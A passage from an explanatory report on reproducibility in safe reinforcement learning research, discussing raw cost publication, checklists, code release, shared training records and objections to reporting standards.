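| Worst 5% average at most 25 | 104 | Not safe |
| No unsafe step in any episode | 55% have at least one | Not safe |

These verdicts are based on comparing the measured values with the limits, without allowing for error. They apply only to these ten agents, since agents retrained with a limit of 10 might meet it.

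Readers can't calculate discounted totals or the longest run of unsafe steps from episode totals, so the team would do better to publish the cost at each step. For this robot, that means 2 million zeros and ones, which fit in a 250-kilobyte file.

Published inputs also let readers catch mistakes. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) estimate a language model's real-world risk by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Their table includes both inputs, so readers can check the results. For violence and extremism, the inputs are 19.4% and 0.79%, which give about 0.15% of all requests, but the table gives 1.15%. For sexual content, the inputs give 0.90%, but the table gives 0.12%. Violence is the largest of the four risks in the printed results, but sexual content is the largest when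 the risks are recalculated from the inputs.

### Do checklists and code release work?

The evidence for releasing code is fairly good, though it comes from a small sample. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

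Success was less likely when the data was poorly documented, but not when the code was. If this finding carries over to reinforcement learning, with the environment in place of the dataset, a vague description of the environment used matters more than untidy code.

Released code can still contain errors. Anyone who reran the original charging benchmark would have reproduced its inflated rejection count. Pineau and colleagues accept that rebuilding a method from its description has value, but point out that a result is much easier to check with the original code.

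Their report covers NeurIPS 2019, which introduced the checklist and told authors it expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented new algorithms. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% the year before to 74.4%. Code sharing was already growing at other conferences, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

The checklist's effects are less clear. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Authors said they had defined their measures and statistics in 87% of submissions. But they marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions, even though only 9% were mainly theoretical. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better in review, but this could be because careful researchers write better papers and fill in forms more fully. Pineau and colleagues found no firm evidence that the checklist affected quality.

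They cite a more encouraging result from medicine, where Turner and colleagues found in 2012 that CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, made reports more complete. A checklist for safety claims would mainly need to do the same, though a complete report can still describe a bad experiment.

Moumni and colleagues tested their checklist when they rebuilt the charging benchmark, and three of the eight checks caught two new defects. The first was a list of available actions in the wrong format, which crashed the program as soon as a station filled up. Somebody would presumably have noticed the crash without a checklist. The second was the fault that left cars at the stations after charging. It is better evidence for the checklist because the simulation kept running, with the stations full for 585 consecutive episodes. The team found the fault by comparing the agent's records with direct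 measurements from the simulator.

The team found three other defects, which were not on the list, through a more general inspection of the software. One made the program simulate three traffic periods when the team had asked for one. Another produced a results file without column headings, and the third garbled the program's output during automated tests. The checklist therefore caught two of the five defects when the people who wrote it used it on the project it came from. Each check takes well under a day, so the checks are worthwhile even with that modest record, but nobody has yet reported how the checklist performs on another team's code.

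Checklists also depend on authors answering accurately. In 2019, reviewers confirmed that code was present for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had included it. Independent attempts to repeat the work are a stronger test. Participants in that year's reproducibility challenge took on 173 papers. The challenge continues, and in 2026 NeurIPS invites editors at the journal TMLR to nominate accepted reproducibility papers.

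### Sharing complete training records

Open RL Benchmark shows that sharing raw results on a large scale is practical. Huang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 training runs, which took more than eight years of computing time. Each record contains the full settings, software versions, exact command, random seed and measurements throughout training. For one of the libraries, a tool prints the commands needed to repeat a given run.

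Other researchers can use these records as baselines. Huang and colleagues tested a change to PPO in 15 environments by making three new runs in each and comparing them with existing records. They didn't have to retrain the baseline, and they could be sure that both versions had the same settings.

Raw data also lets readers draw their own shaded band around a learning curve instead of guessing what the published one represents. Huang and colleagues found that the band represents one standard deviation in some influential papers, half of one in others, and the full range or a confidence interval elsewhere. Several papers don't explain it at all.

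Different libraries in the collection use different names for the same measurement, and the collection has no system for tracking versions of a run. It also covers none of the main safe reinforcement learning suites. A similar collection for safety would need to record cost as well as return, and to include separate test episodes for each final policy, since training records mix the behaviour of thousands of successive policies.

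### Objections and partial remedies

When a simulator is confidential because it contains patient records or a company's designs, Pineau and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a public benchmark. *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021) provides one option, an adjustable suite that adds difficulties of real systems, such as delays, noise and safety constraints, to standard robot tasks. Such results let outsiders check the algorithm, though not the confidential simulator. A team can also usually state its cost function, limit and risk measure without releasing the simulator.

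Page limits are a weaker excuse for leaving out details. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but doesn't limit appendices, so the full description of a custom environment can go there. The definition of "safe" needs only a few sentences and belongs in the main text, because reviewers may treat an appendix as optional reading.

A more serious difficulty is that extra training runs take computing time, whereas writing down a cost limit does not. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested only two algorithms because they felt that the environmental impact of thousands more experiments outweighed the likely insight. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents cope with changed rules, proposes a track that needs less computing because it uses fewer seeds and a fixed subset of tasks. Researchers would declare these reductions in advance and report the computing time. Declaring them in advance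 stops a team from quietly cutting seeds after a good early result, but a team with three runs should still limit its claims to those three agents rather than generalise to the method.

The hardest objection to a fixed standard is that it can reward methods for doing well on a poor measure. If every paper has to report mean cost against a limit of 25, researchers will develop methods that score well on mean cost, whatever happens in the worst episodes. Yu and colleagues see this danger in their review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, most of them for language models. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

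A reporting standard is less vulnerable to this than a scoring standard because it leaves the choice of measure open. A team that thinks mean cost is misleading can use CVaR and publish the episode costs, so that others can still calculate the mean. Publishing raw costs doesn't remove the problem completely, since they still depend on what the designer chose to count. If the designer didn't count broken vases, a robot that knocks them over incurs no cost for it. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend that authors list the risks their benchmark leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 do. In the example of the hazard-avoiding robot, the sentence about the vase identifies such a risk.
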